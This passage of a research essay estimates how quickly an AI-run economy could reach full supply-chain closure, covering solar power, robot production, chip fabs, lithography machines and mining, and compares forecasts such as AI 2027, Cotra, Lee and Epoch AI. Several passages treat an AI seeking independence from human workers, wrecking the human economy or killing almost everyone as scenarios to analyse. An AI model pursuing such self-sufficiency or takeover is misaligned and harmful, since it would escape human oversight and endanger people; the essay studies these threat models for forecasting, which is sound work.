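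Materials would run short sooner, because at 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond what the world uses now, the design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium. Binder thinks that seawater could supply the iodine and that designers could avoid cesium. The converters also need about 100 metric tons of silicon switches per gigawatt, so this power supply can't reach closure before some chipmaking does.

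### Robots, power lines and waiting lists

The design's largest assumption is "abundant robot labor," and Binder's figures allow an estimate of how much it would need. A 1,000-kilometer line for one gigawatt needs about 13,000 metric tons of steel towers. At Binder's rate of 24 working hours per ton, putting up the towers and stringing the line would take about 330,000 hours, and installing the batteries would take another 230,000. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day could finish both in four weeks.

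Doubling an 18-terawatt system, close to the world's present energy use, in two weeks would take about 36 million robots for the lines and batteries alone. That is more robots than the United States has four years into Binder's build-up, so such fast doubling at that scale belongs to a late stage of the industrial explosion and is little guide to the years when the first mines and power stations lose their crews. Because the film is short-lived, robots would also have to replace the entire system every year even if it stopped growing. If the robots ever stopped, the system would fail faster than today's panels would. Epoch AI wants studies like Binder's to vary their assumptions about AI, and the number of robots would be a good one to start with.

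Today, a power company may wait years for a large gas turbine or transformer, and a connection to the American grid can take years more. PwC's data-center companies want their electricity within 18 months. These waits depend on the number of orders ahead of the buyer as well as how fast a factory works. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order, the next buyer waits three years for something that takes months to build. Tripling the factory's output would cut the wait to one year, even if each transformer still took as long to build. Binder leaves out these queues, but early buyers would still face them, and robots can shorten them only after they have been used to build more factories.

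An AI company could avoid much of the wait by putting its data centers beside the solar panels. In Binder's calculations, removing the 1,000-kilometer power line cuts the payback time from 10.4 days to 4.3 and the doubling time, including delays, from 16 days to 10. A data center can go almost anywhere with sunlight and a network connection, so it could stop depending on the public grid years before robots run that grid.

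## Chip fabrication

A data center with its own solar panels could do without the public grid, but it would still need new processors as the old ones failed. Robots may well arrive early in fabs, because fabs are already among the most automated factories and the shortage of AI chips makes extra output very valuable. But thousands of specialists keep fabs running with knowledge that nobody has written down, and a long chain of suppliers makes the machines inside them, so fabs might also be where the last human workers remain.

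The arguments for early and late automation of chip fabrication are partly about different tasks. Robots might run an existing fab, build a new one, or make the machines that fill it. The argument for early automation is mostly about running existing fabs, while the supply chain matters most for making the machines. Most published sequences treat all three tasks as one step.

### What people still do in a fab

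Chipmakers have used robots to move material since the 1980s. In a modern fab, hoists on ceiling rails carry boxes of wafers between machines. The industry calls a fab that runs without people *lights-out*. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart manufacturing makes gains in chip industry*, the aims are to keep every machine available, avoid unplanned stops for maintenance, and have software send each batch to its next machine in real time.

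Workers in the newest fabs still unpack products and move materials between floors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. In older fabs, they also push wafer boxes on carts. A manager at the robot maker Kuka says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* that some of these older buildings have ceilings too low for hoists, so he sees wheeled robots as the replacement for hand-pushed carts.

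Maintenance is harder to automate than carrying boxes. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September 2026, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to start with preventive maintenance, which means cleaning and replacing parts before they fail. Contractors and on-site engineers do this work now. The parts sit in different places on each type of machine, so Samsung has to standardize the procedures before robots can follow them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team is reportedly still mapping routes and collecting data.

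Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, launched a maintenance robot called Dextro in 2024. It installs, secures and cleans parts that wear out, but such robots rely on human direction. Around the same time Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's Texas fab, said that fitting a rubber seal or driving a screw was still a significant challenge for robot hands. He counted 23 independent movements in a human hand, more than in most robot hands. Robot hands may have improved since, but Warner, who works in a fab, had the same doubt as Lee.

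Robots are doing better at inspection, though someone else still has to fix the faults they find. At GlobalFoundries' plants in Singapore, two four-legged robots completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026 in the areas that support the production floor, with a 99% mission success rate. The company will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs it can do, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026).

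Diagnosing a fault in the chips themselves is mostly office work. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes transistors that switch on at the wrong voltage, which points to a problem with the thin insulating layer inside each one. Engineers then search the sensor signals and maintenance history of the one or two machines that make that layer. AI could do much of this without a body, just as software at Google already identifies the faulty part in a server and leaves the swap to a technician.

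Lee estimates that automation would replace thousands of workers at a TSMC fab. It is hard to judge how close robots are to replacing them. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) points out that the news about Samsung's robot team gives no figures for how long a robot takes on each task or how often a person has to step in.

The companies' targets go well beyond this evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* reported a goal of fully unmanned production. Samsung and SK hynix have both outlined plans for an autonomous fab by 2030, but either could meet that target with a single showcase plant while people staffed all its others. Warner expects a long period in which humanoid robots work beside people and gradually take on harder tasks.

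### What a fab owner would gain

Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, thought the reward for automating a fab was obvious, but Lee wasn't sure. The owner would save thousands of salaries, but Lee asked whether the fab would run dramatically faster without people. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work, and that people stay because something occasionally breaks and fixing it takes someone with rare knowledge who is willing to work nights.

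A hypothetical fab shows why his question matters. Suppose it sells $10 billion of chips a year and pays 3,000 workers $100,000 each. The payroll is $300 million, or 3% of sales, so robots that raised output by 4% would be worth more than robots that only replaced the staff. Faster repairs are one way to raise output. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, costs about $200 million, or about $110,000 a day over five years, whether it runs or not.

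Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more fabs, though she expects each fab to speed up somewhat too. Collier added that plans to bring chipmaking back to the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but still suspected that the shortage was of expertise rather than manual labor.

Chipmakers' behavior supports Collier's view of how large the incentive is. Memory chipmakers are automating older fabs to increase their output while they build new ones. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Samsung would use more than 50,000 NVIDIA GPUs in chip manufacturing, with autonomous fabs as one aim.

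Profit gives owners good reason to automate most fab jobs early, but little reason to automate the last ones. Once robots had replaced 95% of the workers in the hypothetical fab, replacing the last 150 would save $15 million a year, or 0.15% of sales. If those 150 also handled the strangest faults, a sensible owner would keep them. An AI that wanted to be independent of people would have its own motive to replace them too.

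### If every chip worker vanished

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that so much of the knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that workers have it but haven't written it down.

His case is harder than the one AI would face in some ways and easier in others. The people in it would have no warning, whereas AI companies can spend years recording what chip workers do. But those people would still have human hands, working mines and power stations, and other industries to supply them. An AI that had lost all its human workers would have to run everything else at the same time as the chip factories.

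Cotra gives two answers. First, AI systems will already have the knowledge. Companies would train them on it because automating the Taiwanese specialist's job is profitable. They would use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system when its attempts succeed. Second, AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need the specialist. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Cotra adds that her even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years already assume that companies automate physical work and software in parallel and that AI becomes much more intelligent.

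Training AI on fab workers' knowledge works best where that knowledge leaves a trace in data. Fabs already log sensor readings and machine events. A log may show that a technician changed a setting but not why, yet a model trained on thousands of such changes and the wafers that followed could learn much of the reason. Logs don't capture the feel of seating a seal correctly, so someone would have to record that kind of work, as Rivian does by having workers wear cameras. Collier's worry about obscure suppliers also applies, since nobody may bother to train an AI on the work of a small firm that makes one valve.

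Learning by trial doesn't need those records, but it takes time. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically spends two to three months in the fab, and some mistakes show up only in the final tests. Ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the last one's results, would take about two years. A million AI researchers could test many variations in each round and study the results more thoroughly, but couldn't get the wafers sooner. Restarting within weeks is therefore implausible, but a restart would take Lee's decades only if it needed a very large number of rounds.

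New lithography machines offer a rough comparison. Intel and ASML finished setting up the first commercial High NA machine, the successor to today's EUV tools, at Intel's Oregon research site in 2024. By July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel was using the technology on certain layers of a processor it sells. Intel and ASML, who knew the machine best, therefore took about two years to get from installation to mass production. Some of that time may have been due to commercial decisions, because Intel can also make those layers on its older EUV machines.

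An AI starting from textbooks would also have to make new chips before too many of its existing processors failed. It might take anywhere from a couple of years to a couple of decades for half of them to fail.

Two kinds of evidence would help decide between Lee and Cotra. Samsung and GlobalFoundries could publish how often a person has to step in when a maintenance robot fails. A rate that fell steadily toward zero would weaken Lee's point about the last 1%, while one that levelled off at one job in a hundred would support it. Companies could also move an AI system from the fab where it trained to one with different machines and measure how long it took to reach the same *yield*, the share of chips that work. If it needed as long as a new human crew, the knowledge would be as hard to transfer as Lee fears.

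The most direct test of Cotra's second answer would be to give the system a fault that was not in its training. Success at familiar maintenance, which is Samsung's goal, would support only her claim about training. Her proposed map of what people and robots do at each step would show whether the number of people was falling, but not whether the remaining people were hard to replace.

### How long fabs and their machines take

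New fabs take years to build and bring into production. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Part of the wait comes after the building is ready. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, more than a year passes between the delivery of a lithography machine and the sale of chips from a new production line.

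Human work takes up much of that year. ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness* describes technicians moving the machines into place, installing them and getting them working under the direction of the manufacturers' engineers. ABM supplies such technicians, so it has an interest in stressing how much they matter. Still, the arrangement already resembles AI-directed human labor, except that engineers give the directions.

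Older lithography machines could be delivered in three to six months, according to an analyst's question in a Dolphin Research transcript. An EUV machine takes months to assemble, and one missing part can stall the work (Jacobs, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). The queue for one is much longer than the assembly time. ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for the year, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028.

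By October ASML was considering making perhaps a dozen more machines than the 110 it had planned for 2028, and its chief executive still expected supply to fall short in both years. According to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), new capacity in Eindhoven won't be ready before 2029, and the company is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030. A customer without a reservation who wanted one more machine in late 2026 could therefore wait three years or longer, even though a machine takes months to build. TSMC said in July that it didn't expect equipment to limit its expansion, presumably because it had ordered early.

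At 30% growth a year, machine output doubles every 2.6 years, which bears on a reader's doubt that Binder's economy could double its production of advanced chips every year. Starting from 65 machines in 2026, six years of 30% growth would give about 310 machines a year, while six yearly doublings would give more than 4,000. Binder replied that chips are a small share of output, but an industry's share of spending doesn't determine how quickly it can expand.

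The 30% isn't a physical limit, though. ASML is careful not to build for demand that might disappear, and it now asks for down payments that its finance chief calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It probably raised output by nearly half in 2026, since Jacobs' figures imply that it sold about 44 EUV machines in 2025. Chip output can also grow faster than the number of machines, because the current standard model prints 230 wafers an hour and its predecessor 160, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

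Robots would have a lot of work to take over at ASML, which makes lithography machines. In 2025 it had more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers and sold 535 lithography systems, about one for every 82 employees, though many of those employees do research or service machines already in use. Service and upgrades brought in 30% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026. ASML also reused 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories. A robot in a fab could swap a worn module for a refurbished one, but a person in a workshop elsewhere would have done the refurbishing.

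An AI that only wanted to survive could copy existing chipmaking machines, which is easier than inventing new ones. ASML spent almost ten years developing High-NA lithography, but a fab can make good AI chips without it.

### Running, building and equipping a fab

The table shows how the main scenarios and models handle each achievement.

| Source | Running an existing fab | Building a new fab | Making the machines |
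|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Needed for self-sufficiency; no separate date | Needed for self-sufficiency; no separate date | Needed for self-sufficiency; no separate date |
| *AI 2027* | Implied by mid-2030 | Implied by mid-2030 | Implied by mid-2030 |
| *AI 2040* | No date | A reviewer warns that robots could rebuild fabs quickly; no date | No date |
| Laine | No date | The US nearly makes all its own chips by 2034; who builds or runs the fabs not stated | No date |
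| Forethought | By the end of its undated second stage | By the end of its undated second stage | By the end of its undated second stage |
| Binder | Assumed from the start | Assumed from the start, with months to start up | Assumed from the start |

None of them separates the three in time, so any gap has to come from build times. Suppose that on a single day robots became able to do all the work in fabs and at toolmakers, and there were enough of them. They could run the existing fabs at once. A new fab would need a building, which might take a year at best, and then more than a year to install the machines and start producing chips for sale. The shortest gap between running a fab and having a new one in production is therefore about two years, or three and a half at the pace of TSMC's Arizona fab.

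Making the machines for a new fab needn't add to its construction time. While some robots put up the building, others could assemble the machines in the existing factories of ASML and its suppliers, so that both are ready at the same time.

The wait is longer if the old toolmaking factories are too small or too damaged to use. As of October 2026, ASML's Eindhoven expansion was still more than two years from opening, which suggests that a new factory takes about two and a half years. Assembling the machines adds six months and getting chips from them adds a year, for a total of about four years, or two years after the first new fab. These figures are minimums because they hold only if robots learn a lens maker's work on the same day as a fab technician's. One toolmaker has 5,100 suppliers, and the slowest could easily take years longer.

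At today's pace, the minimums make it hard to explain how *AI 2027* replaces all of Agent-5's chips with new hardware under the 2029 deal. Its special economic zones open in mid-2028, so a fab started there on the first day would begin selling chips in mid-2030, just as the AI kills almost everyone. The new hardware would have to come from fabs that already existed. If superintelligent managers built everything five times faster, as *AI 2027* guesses, the same fab could deliver by late 2028. But better management would do little to shorten the time wafers take to pass through hundreds of steps.

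## Mining and raw materials

Robots that could build, equip and run a fab would still need silicon, gases, chemicals and metals from elsewhere. Even so, most published sequences put mining last or give it no date. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy buys from human mines until it is about as large as the human economy. Laine mentions mining robots but does not say when the first mine will run without human workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the autonomous sector initially takes in goods from outside. The shared reason is that an AI can buy ore and copper today, but not ten million capable robots.

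A reader of Forethought's paper argued that it ignored basic economics, since robot factories can't build more factories from nothing and heavy demand would raise the prices of energy and raw materials. How much this matters depends on the share of growth that materials account for, which Binder has calculated.

### What worse ores would cost

Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder concludes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Mining's share is higher in an economy that mostly builds, at roughly 4% of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings. Binder multiplies the equipment that each kind of mine needs and recalculates the growth rate. Without any multiplier, the rate is 0.79 a year if plants run day and night and firms pay for robots and computing.

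| Industry that needs more equipment | Growth at 2× | Growth at 5× | Growth at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Nonmetallic minerals, such as sand and stone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| All of them at once | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

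His conclusion holds for metals but not for oil and gas. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy would take about 11 months to double, two weeks longer than before. The same increase for oil and gas would lengthen the doubling time to about three years.

Binder also estimates how much worse ores would get as the economy grew. Halving an ore's metal content means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same metal, so he assumes it doubles the equipment needed. Copper ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million metric tons, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about another 800 million tons. By then the worst ore in use would hold 0.37% copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per ton of copper as today. They would need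 twice as much in an economy five times today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size.

The tenfold figure looks too low. By Binder's own rule, an economy ten times larger needs about 7,200 million tons of new copper, but he cites total resources of only 5,000 to 6,000 million tons, including undiscovered deposits. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are spread through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and freeing them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder concedes that his smooth trend probably breaks down near this point, but expects aluminum to replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

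A few minor metals are harder to replace. One is dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures. An economy ten times larger would need seven times as much mining equipment per ton of dysprosium, because miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. A reader calculated that producing today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The reader accepted that people would use less as prices rose but pointed out that gold is fairly important in electronics.

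Oil is the only resource Binder expects to truly run short. He estimates that building today's factories, roads and equipment used 500 billion barrels, about a third of the oil extracted so far. Even if no oil went to transport, building an economy four times as large would take another 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Because an economy could switch to electricity, the oil shortage would slow growth rather than end it.

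### How long a mine takes to open

These growth rates are for an economy whose mines open on schedule. Under Binder's rule for construction delays, a mine that took four years to build would count as needing about five times as much equipment. Subtracting the reductions for metals, sand and stone in the table's 5× column leaves a growth rate of about 0.72, which lengthens the doubling time by only a month.

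Four years is fast, though. A mine commonly takes well over a decade to get from discovery to first production, and much of that time is spent on exploration and permits. According to Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials*, a summary of a conference session, permits take ten years in Canada and 30 to 90 days in Saudi Arabia. Waiting for a permit ties up little equipment, so it has little effect on the growth formula, but it still limits how soon a new mine can open.

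In Binder's build-up, American metal production doubles within months, before anyone could open a new mine, so the extra ore or scrap would have to come from existing sources. That is plausible at first, because the United States makes only about 4% of the world's steel. Copper may be tighter, since the session summary forecasts that demand will double by 2035 and supply will fall 30% short, even without an industrial explosion.

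*Energy, Minerals, and the Physical Stack Behind AI* (Caldwell, Baglino and Price-Wright, 2026) discusses how automation could speed up mining and refining, but its summary gives no figure for the time saved. The conversation appears on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in companies doing this work.

### Someone at the mine in Chile

In his debate with Cotra, Lee raises an objection that doesn't depend on prices. He argues that even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person would have to be there for the rest, and that jobs like mining and logging are spread too widely for one group of people to do them all.

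On this view, the number of sites sets a minimum number of workers. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the supply chain draws on 5,000 mines and quarries and each needs four shifts of five people, it needs 100,000 workers, even if robots do nearly all the digging. A smaller AI population could manage with fewer mines, but not proportionally fewer, because it would still need most of the same materials.

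The Chilean state company Codelco has used driverless trucks at its Gabriela Mistral copper mine since the mine opened in 2008, and hundreds of people still work there. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks, drills and ore trains that staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia started using 100 driverless electric trucks. People at such mines still load explosives, change tires, repair trucks, and clear and repair the crushers and conveyors. AI could take over the supervisors' jobs in Perth well before it could do this physical work.

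Ore haulage was automated long before server repair, although mines are usually expected to automate late because their workers earn low wages. That reasoning fits the hand-dug cobalt mines near Kolwezi much better than Australian iron mines, where truck drivers earn high wages and have to be flown in. The Gabriela Mistral mine is evidence for Lee's view, since it still needs a crew after 18 years of driverless haulage. But its trucks are specialized machines, and nobody has yet tried general-purpose robots on the rest of the work.

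Binder asks what happens to growth if materials cost more, whereas Lee asks whether a mine can run with nobody there. An economy could double every year with 20 people at each mine, because their wages would be a tiny part of its costs, but its mines would stop if those people died. Binder's model assumes that the autonomous sector needs no human labor. He calculates the cost of worse ores, while Lee bases his argument about the last 1% on experience with other robots.

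### A small input that can stop a fab

Mining can't be left out, even though it looks unimportant in Binder's model. The model's recipes are fixed, so an industry that lacks one ingredient produces nothing, however little that ingredient costs.

Quartz for crucibles is the clearest example. *Spruce Pine Powers Worlds Electronics* (2025), a blog post, explains that stray atoms from less pure quartz get into the silicon crystal and change how it conducts. Manufacturers can make very pure silica synthetically at a higher price. Chip buyers would barely notice if crucibles cost ten times as much, so quartz hardly matters for Binder's question. Closure, however, requires someone to build enough synthetic capacity before the natural supply stops, and machines that can run it.

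An AI that had lost its miners could salvage metals. The 800 million tons of copper already in use equal about 35 years of mining at the present rate. Quartz crucibles can't be reused, and fabs also use up gases and chemicals, so these materials could run out long before metals did. Stockpiling helps with quartz, which doesn't spoil, but less with the many process chemicals that do.

### A factory that starts with the mine

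An older line of work begins with mining. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, presents a design for a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from local soil. The study defined closure to include energy and information as well as materials and parts, so the factory would also have to power and direct its own construction.

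One of its measures, the *Tukey ratio*, is the share of the inputs, by mass, that must come from outside. It is 5% for a factory that takes 95 tons from the Moon and 5 from Earth, and zero for one with full closure. To find out what full closure would take, *Feasibility*, the study's engineering section, calculates an *extraction ratio* for each element:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

*O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team assumed to be 93%. *R* is the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machine.

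Lunar soil is 13.2% iron and 6.8% aluminum but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. Suppose a hypothetical machine is 69% iron, 30% aluminum and 1% copper. About six kilograms of soil would supply the iron and aluminum for each kilogram of the machine, but the copper would require about 700 kilograms.

The team's own estimates show the same pattern. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A simpler mix of 28 elements would need 1,631 kilograms, and the 18-element mix in the team's design would need only 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90% closure. *Feasibility* therefore suggests that it may be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and import the rest as "vitamins", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision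 instruments.

The main design for the lunar factory makes its electronics on site, as Freitas and Zachary (1981) also describe. Importing them was only an option, though people often describe it as the plan. The design allots about three tons to electronics production, whereas a single EUV lithography machine today weighs more than the entire seed. The study's materials figures are calculated, but its claim that so small a factory could make its own computers has much weaker support, and advanced AI chips would be far harder to make. The team also admits that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites American manufacturing as proof that full closure in materials is possible, but American manufacturing is enormous and has human workers.

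On the Moon, the seed's robots would first put up solar panels, then the chemical plant that refines the soil, and then the workshops that make and assemble parts. Digging is the easy part. Mining robots account for 3–7% of the seed's estimated mass, and the chemical plant for a quarter to a half. Chip-making comes last if chips are shipped from Earth as "vitamins", which reverses the order in *AI 2027*, where the robot economy has plenty of advanced processors years before it needs its own mines.

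The order of automation differs between the Moon and Earth because the Moon has no economy to trade with. Goods from Earth have to travel by rocket, so a lunar factory makes its heavy, simple goods locally and imports light, complicated ones. On Earth, a robot economy can buy large amounts of metal but not enough robots.

The same NASA team put raw materials last in its demonstration program on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then also make other products. Next it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the last phase it would start from ores and soil. The team expected that phase to be the hardest, because the system would also have to extract every element, alloy and processing chemical it used.

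An AI that wrecked the human economy, as in Clymer's story, would be closer to the case of a self-replicating lunar factory. It would have no one to buy from, and would rely on its stockpile for the processors it couldn't make itself.

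## The gap lengths compared

Mines, fabs and power lines all take a minimum time to build, but most writers give dates for broader stages and count from different events. To make their estimates comparable, the table counts from the day AI can do all cognitive work, meaning any job a person could do remotely at a computer. It gives the time from that day until AI directs human workers on a large scale, until factories make roughly 10 million robots a year, and until machines run a closed supply loop.

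Most entries come from sources described earlier. The exception is a 2025 podcast in which Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, extended current trends to 2040. "Arithmetic" marks a figure calculated by subtracting one date in a source from another.

| Source | Clock starts | Large-scale AI-directed labor | Mass robot output | Closed supply loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2028 | At once | 6 months | 24 months at most (arithmetic) |
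| Cotra | Early 2030s | Not stated | Not stated | 1 year, maybe 2 |
| Greenblatt | About 2034 (arithmetic) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; production parity at about the same time (arithmetic) |
| Laine | About 2030 | Not stated | About 2 years (arithmetic) | Not stated |
| *AI 2040* | About 2035 | Not stated | 3 years before the clock starts (arithmetic) | Not stated |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 2034 or 2035 | Not stated | Within 3 years | About 5 years (arithmetic) |
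| Forethought | Undated | Soon; no figure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Binder | Undated | Not in the model | About 4 years | Assumed possible from the start |
| Lee | Possibly within 10 years | Not stated | 10–20 years after a working prototype | 40 years or more (arithmetic) |

Only *AI 2027* has a figure in all three columns. Its starting point has a smarter AI than the others do. By mid-2028 Agent-5 surpasses human geniuses in every field, whereas Laine's AI in 2030 is only about as good as people at long projects. A smarter AI should get robots built sooner, so part of the difference between these rows comes from the different starting points. Measured from November 2027, when OpenBrain begins using Agent-5, the wait for a million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 13 months instead of six.

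Lee's figure of forty years is the roughest. It is the difference between his fifty-year median for self-sufficiency and the ten years within which he wouldn't be surprised to see AI with the necessary mental abilities.

### Epoch's robots in 2038

The podcast's transcript seldom labels its speakers, but the order of the turns makes them fairly clear. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data, seems to expect AI to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person by 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Jaime Sevilla, the director, says 2034. They expect the economy to be growing by about 10% a year at that point, without many robots. Sevilla thinks much faster growth would need robots, because by Epoch's estimate Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that don't need a body.

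Sevilla then sums up their shared timeline, in which the robots take about three years to build, so there are hundreds of millions or even billions of them by 2038. Edelman adds that by 2040 things go "bananas" and she can no longer forecast them. Both describe the course of events they find most likely. Sevilla's median is later, potentially by a decade, because he can think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

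Edelman's three-year estimate assumes robots that cost $100,000 each. A company spends $100 billion on a million of them, finds them profitable, and spends $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, which buys 100 million. She counts the three years from the first 10,000 robots. Going from 10,000 to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. This build-up is extremely fast, so the podcast's timeline is slower than that of *AI 2027* mostly because it starts seven years later.

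The two also disagree about AI-directed labor. Edelman imagines people holding up a phone that shows them what to do, or wearing a camera through which AI corrects their mistakes, and thinks this could give a billion people or more the skills for technical work. Sevilla guesses that moving workers around in this way might raise robot production by 50%, but not much more. He argues that so many people would be hard to relocate and coordinate, and that they would still have only the machines that already exist. Forethought estimates a tenfold rise in physical output at this stage. Sevilla's objection about machines applies to that estimate too, since much of the gain comes from having more workers and running firms better.

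### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* has the shortest wait for mass robot output, six months, apart from Plan A, where the robots come first. The best check on that figure is Epoch AI's 2026 study of robot production. Averaged over all types of robot, output has been doubling about every three years, but the rate varies enormously by type. Factories made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is 12 million a year, 750 times as many, which would take about 9.5 doublings.

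| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 9.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Average of all robot types | 29 years |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 8 years |
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | Just under 5 years |
| 4.4 months | Needed to get from 2025 output to the scenario's rate by the end of 2028 | 3.5 years |

The three-year average is a poor guide because robot vacuums and factory arms dominate it. Epoch trusts the figure for four-legged robots more than the figure for humanoids, since companies already buy four-legged robots for inspection and security work.

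The last row also makes the scenario look more plausible than it should, because the scenario has most of this growth happen after the special economic zones open in mid-2028. In one of Epoch's illustrations, humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would be about 320,000 a year when the zones open. To reach 12 million a year six months later, it would have to double every five weeks.

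Epoch looks at two things that could prevent this, parts and factories. The tightest limit among the parts is the supply of *reducers*, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in the study needs six of one kind and four of another, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year. If every reducer went into a humanoid, that would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times current output. The scenario's rate is 24 times that. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand.

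Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though. Their tolerances are measured in micrometers, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are expanding fast and accept thin margins. Epoch thinks a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. A plant ordered on the day the zones opened would therefore be finished, at best, just as the scenario's factories are making a million robots a month. By Epoch's estimate of output per square foot, the scenario would need about 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

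Epoch concludes that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. It considers 5 to 10 million plausible and thinks more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The 12 million in *AI 2027* is above the plausible range even after three years.

Kokotajlo would reply that superintelligent managers work about five times faster than human ones, whereas Epoch assumes human managers throughout. Dividing Epoch's optimistic case of three years by Kokotajlo's guess of five gives about seven months, close to the scenario's six. Someone who accepts the factor of five therefore has little reason to call six months absurd, but anyone who rejects it should expect a gap of three years or more. Epoch's study can't settle whether the factor is right, but it shows that the managers would have to speed up toolmaking for reducers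 or design useful robots that need fewer of them. The robot option has some precedent, since software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work.

Epoch also leaves out robots that build robots, which it expects to matter only after the first few waves of production. Its staffing figures suggest that this could begin fairly early. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Edelman suggested in the podcast that 100,000 robots might be enough to speed up robot-making noticeably, while Sevilla thought robots would have to do at least as much work as people before they made a measurable difference. The staffing figures support Edelman's view for final assembly, but they don't include the workers who make the reducers, motors and steel.

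### What car factories could make

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) starts from similar numbers, with humanoids costing about $100,000 each and factories making perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd assumes that costs fall 20% with every doubling of output, as they did for solar energy, although estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings would raise output about a thousandfold and cut the price to about $11,000. If costs fell 5% per doubling, the price would still be $60,000. If they fell 40%, it would be about $600, which is likely less than the cost of materials.

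In his summary *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd's boldest estimate is that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Getting there from 10,000 a year in five years would require output to grow tenfold every year. The fastest wartime growth in Epoch's table is in American synthetic rubber, whose output multiplied by 4.65 each year. At that rate, the same increase would take seven and a half years.

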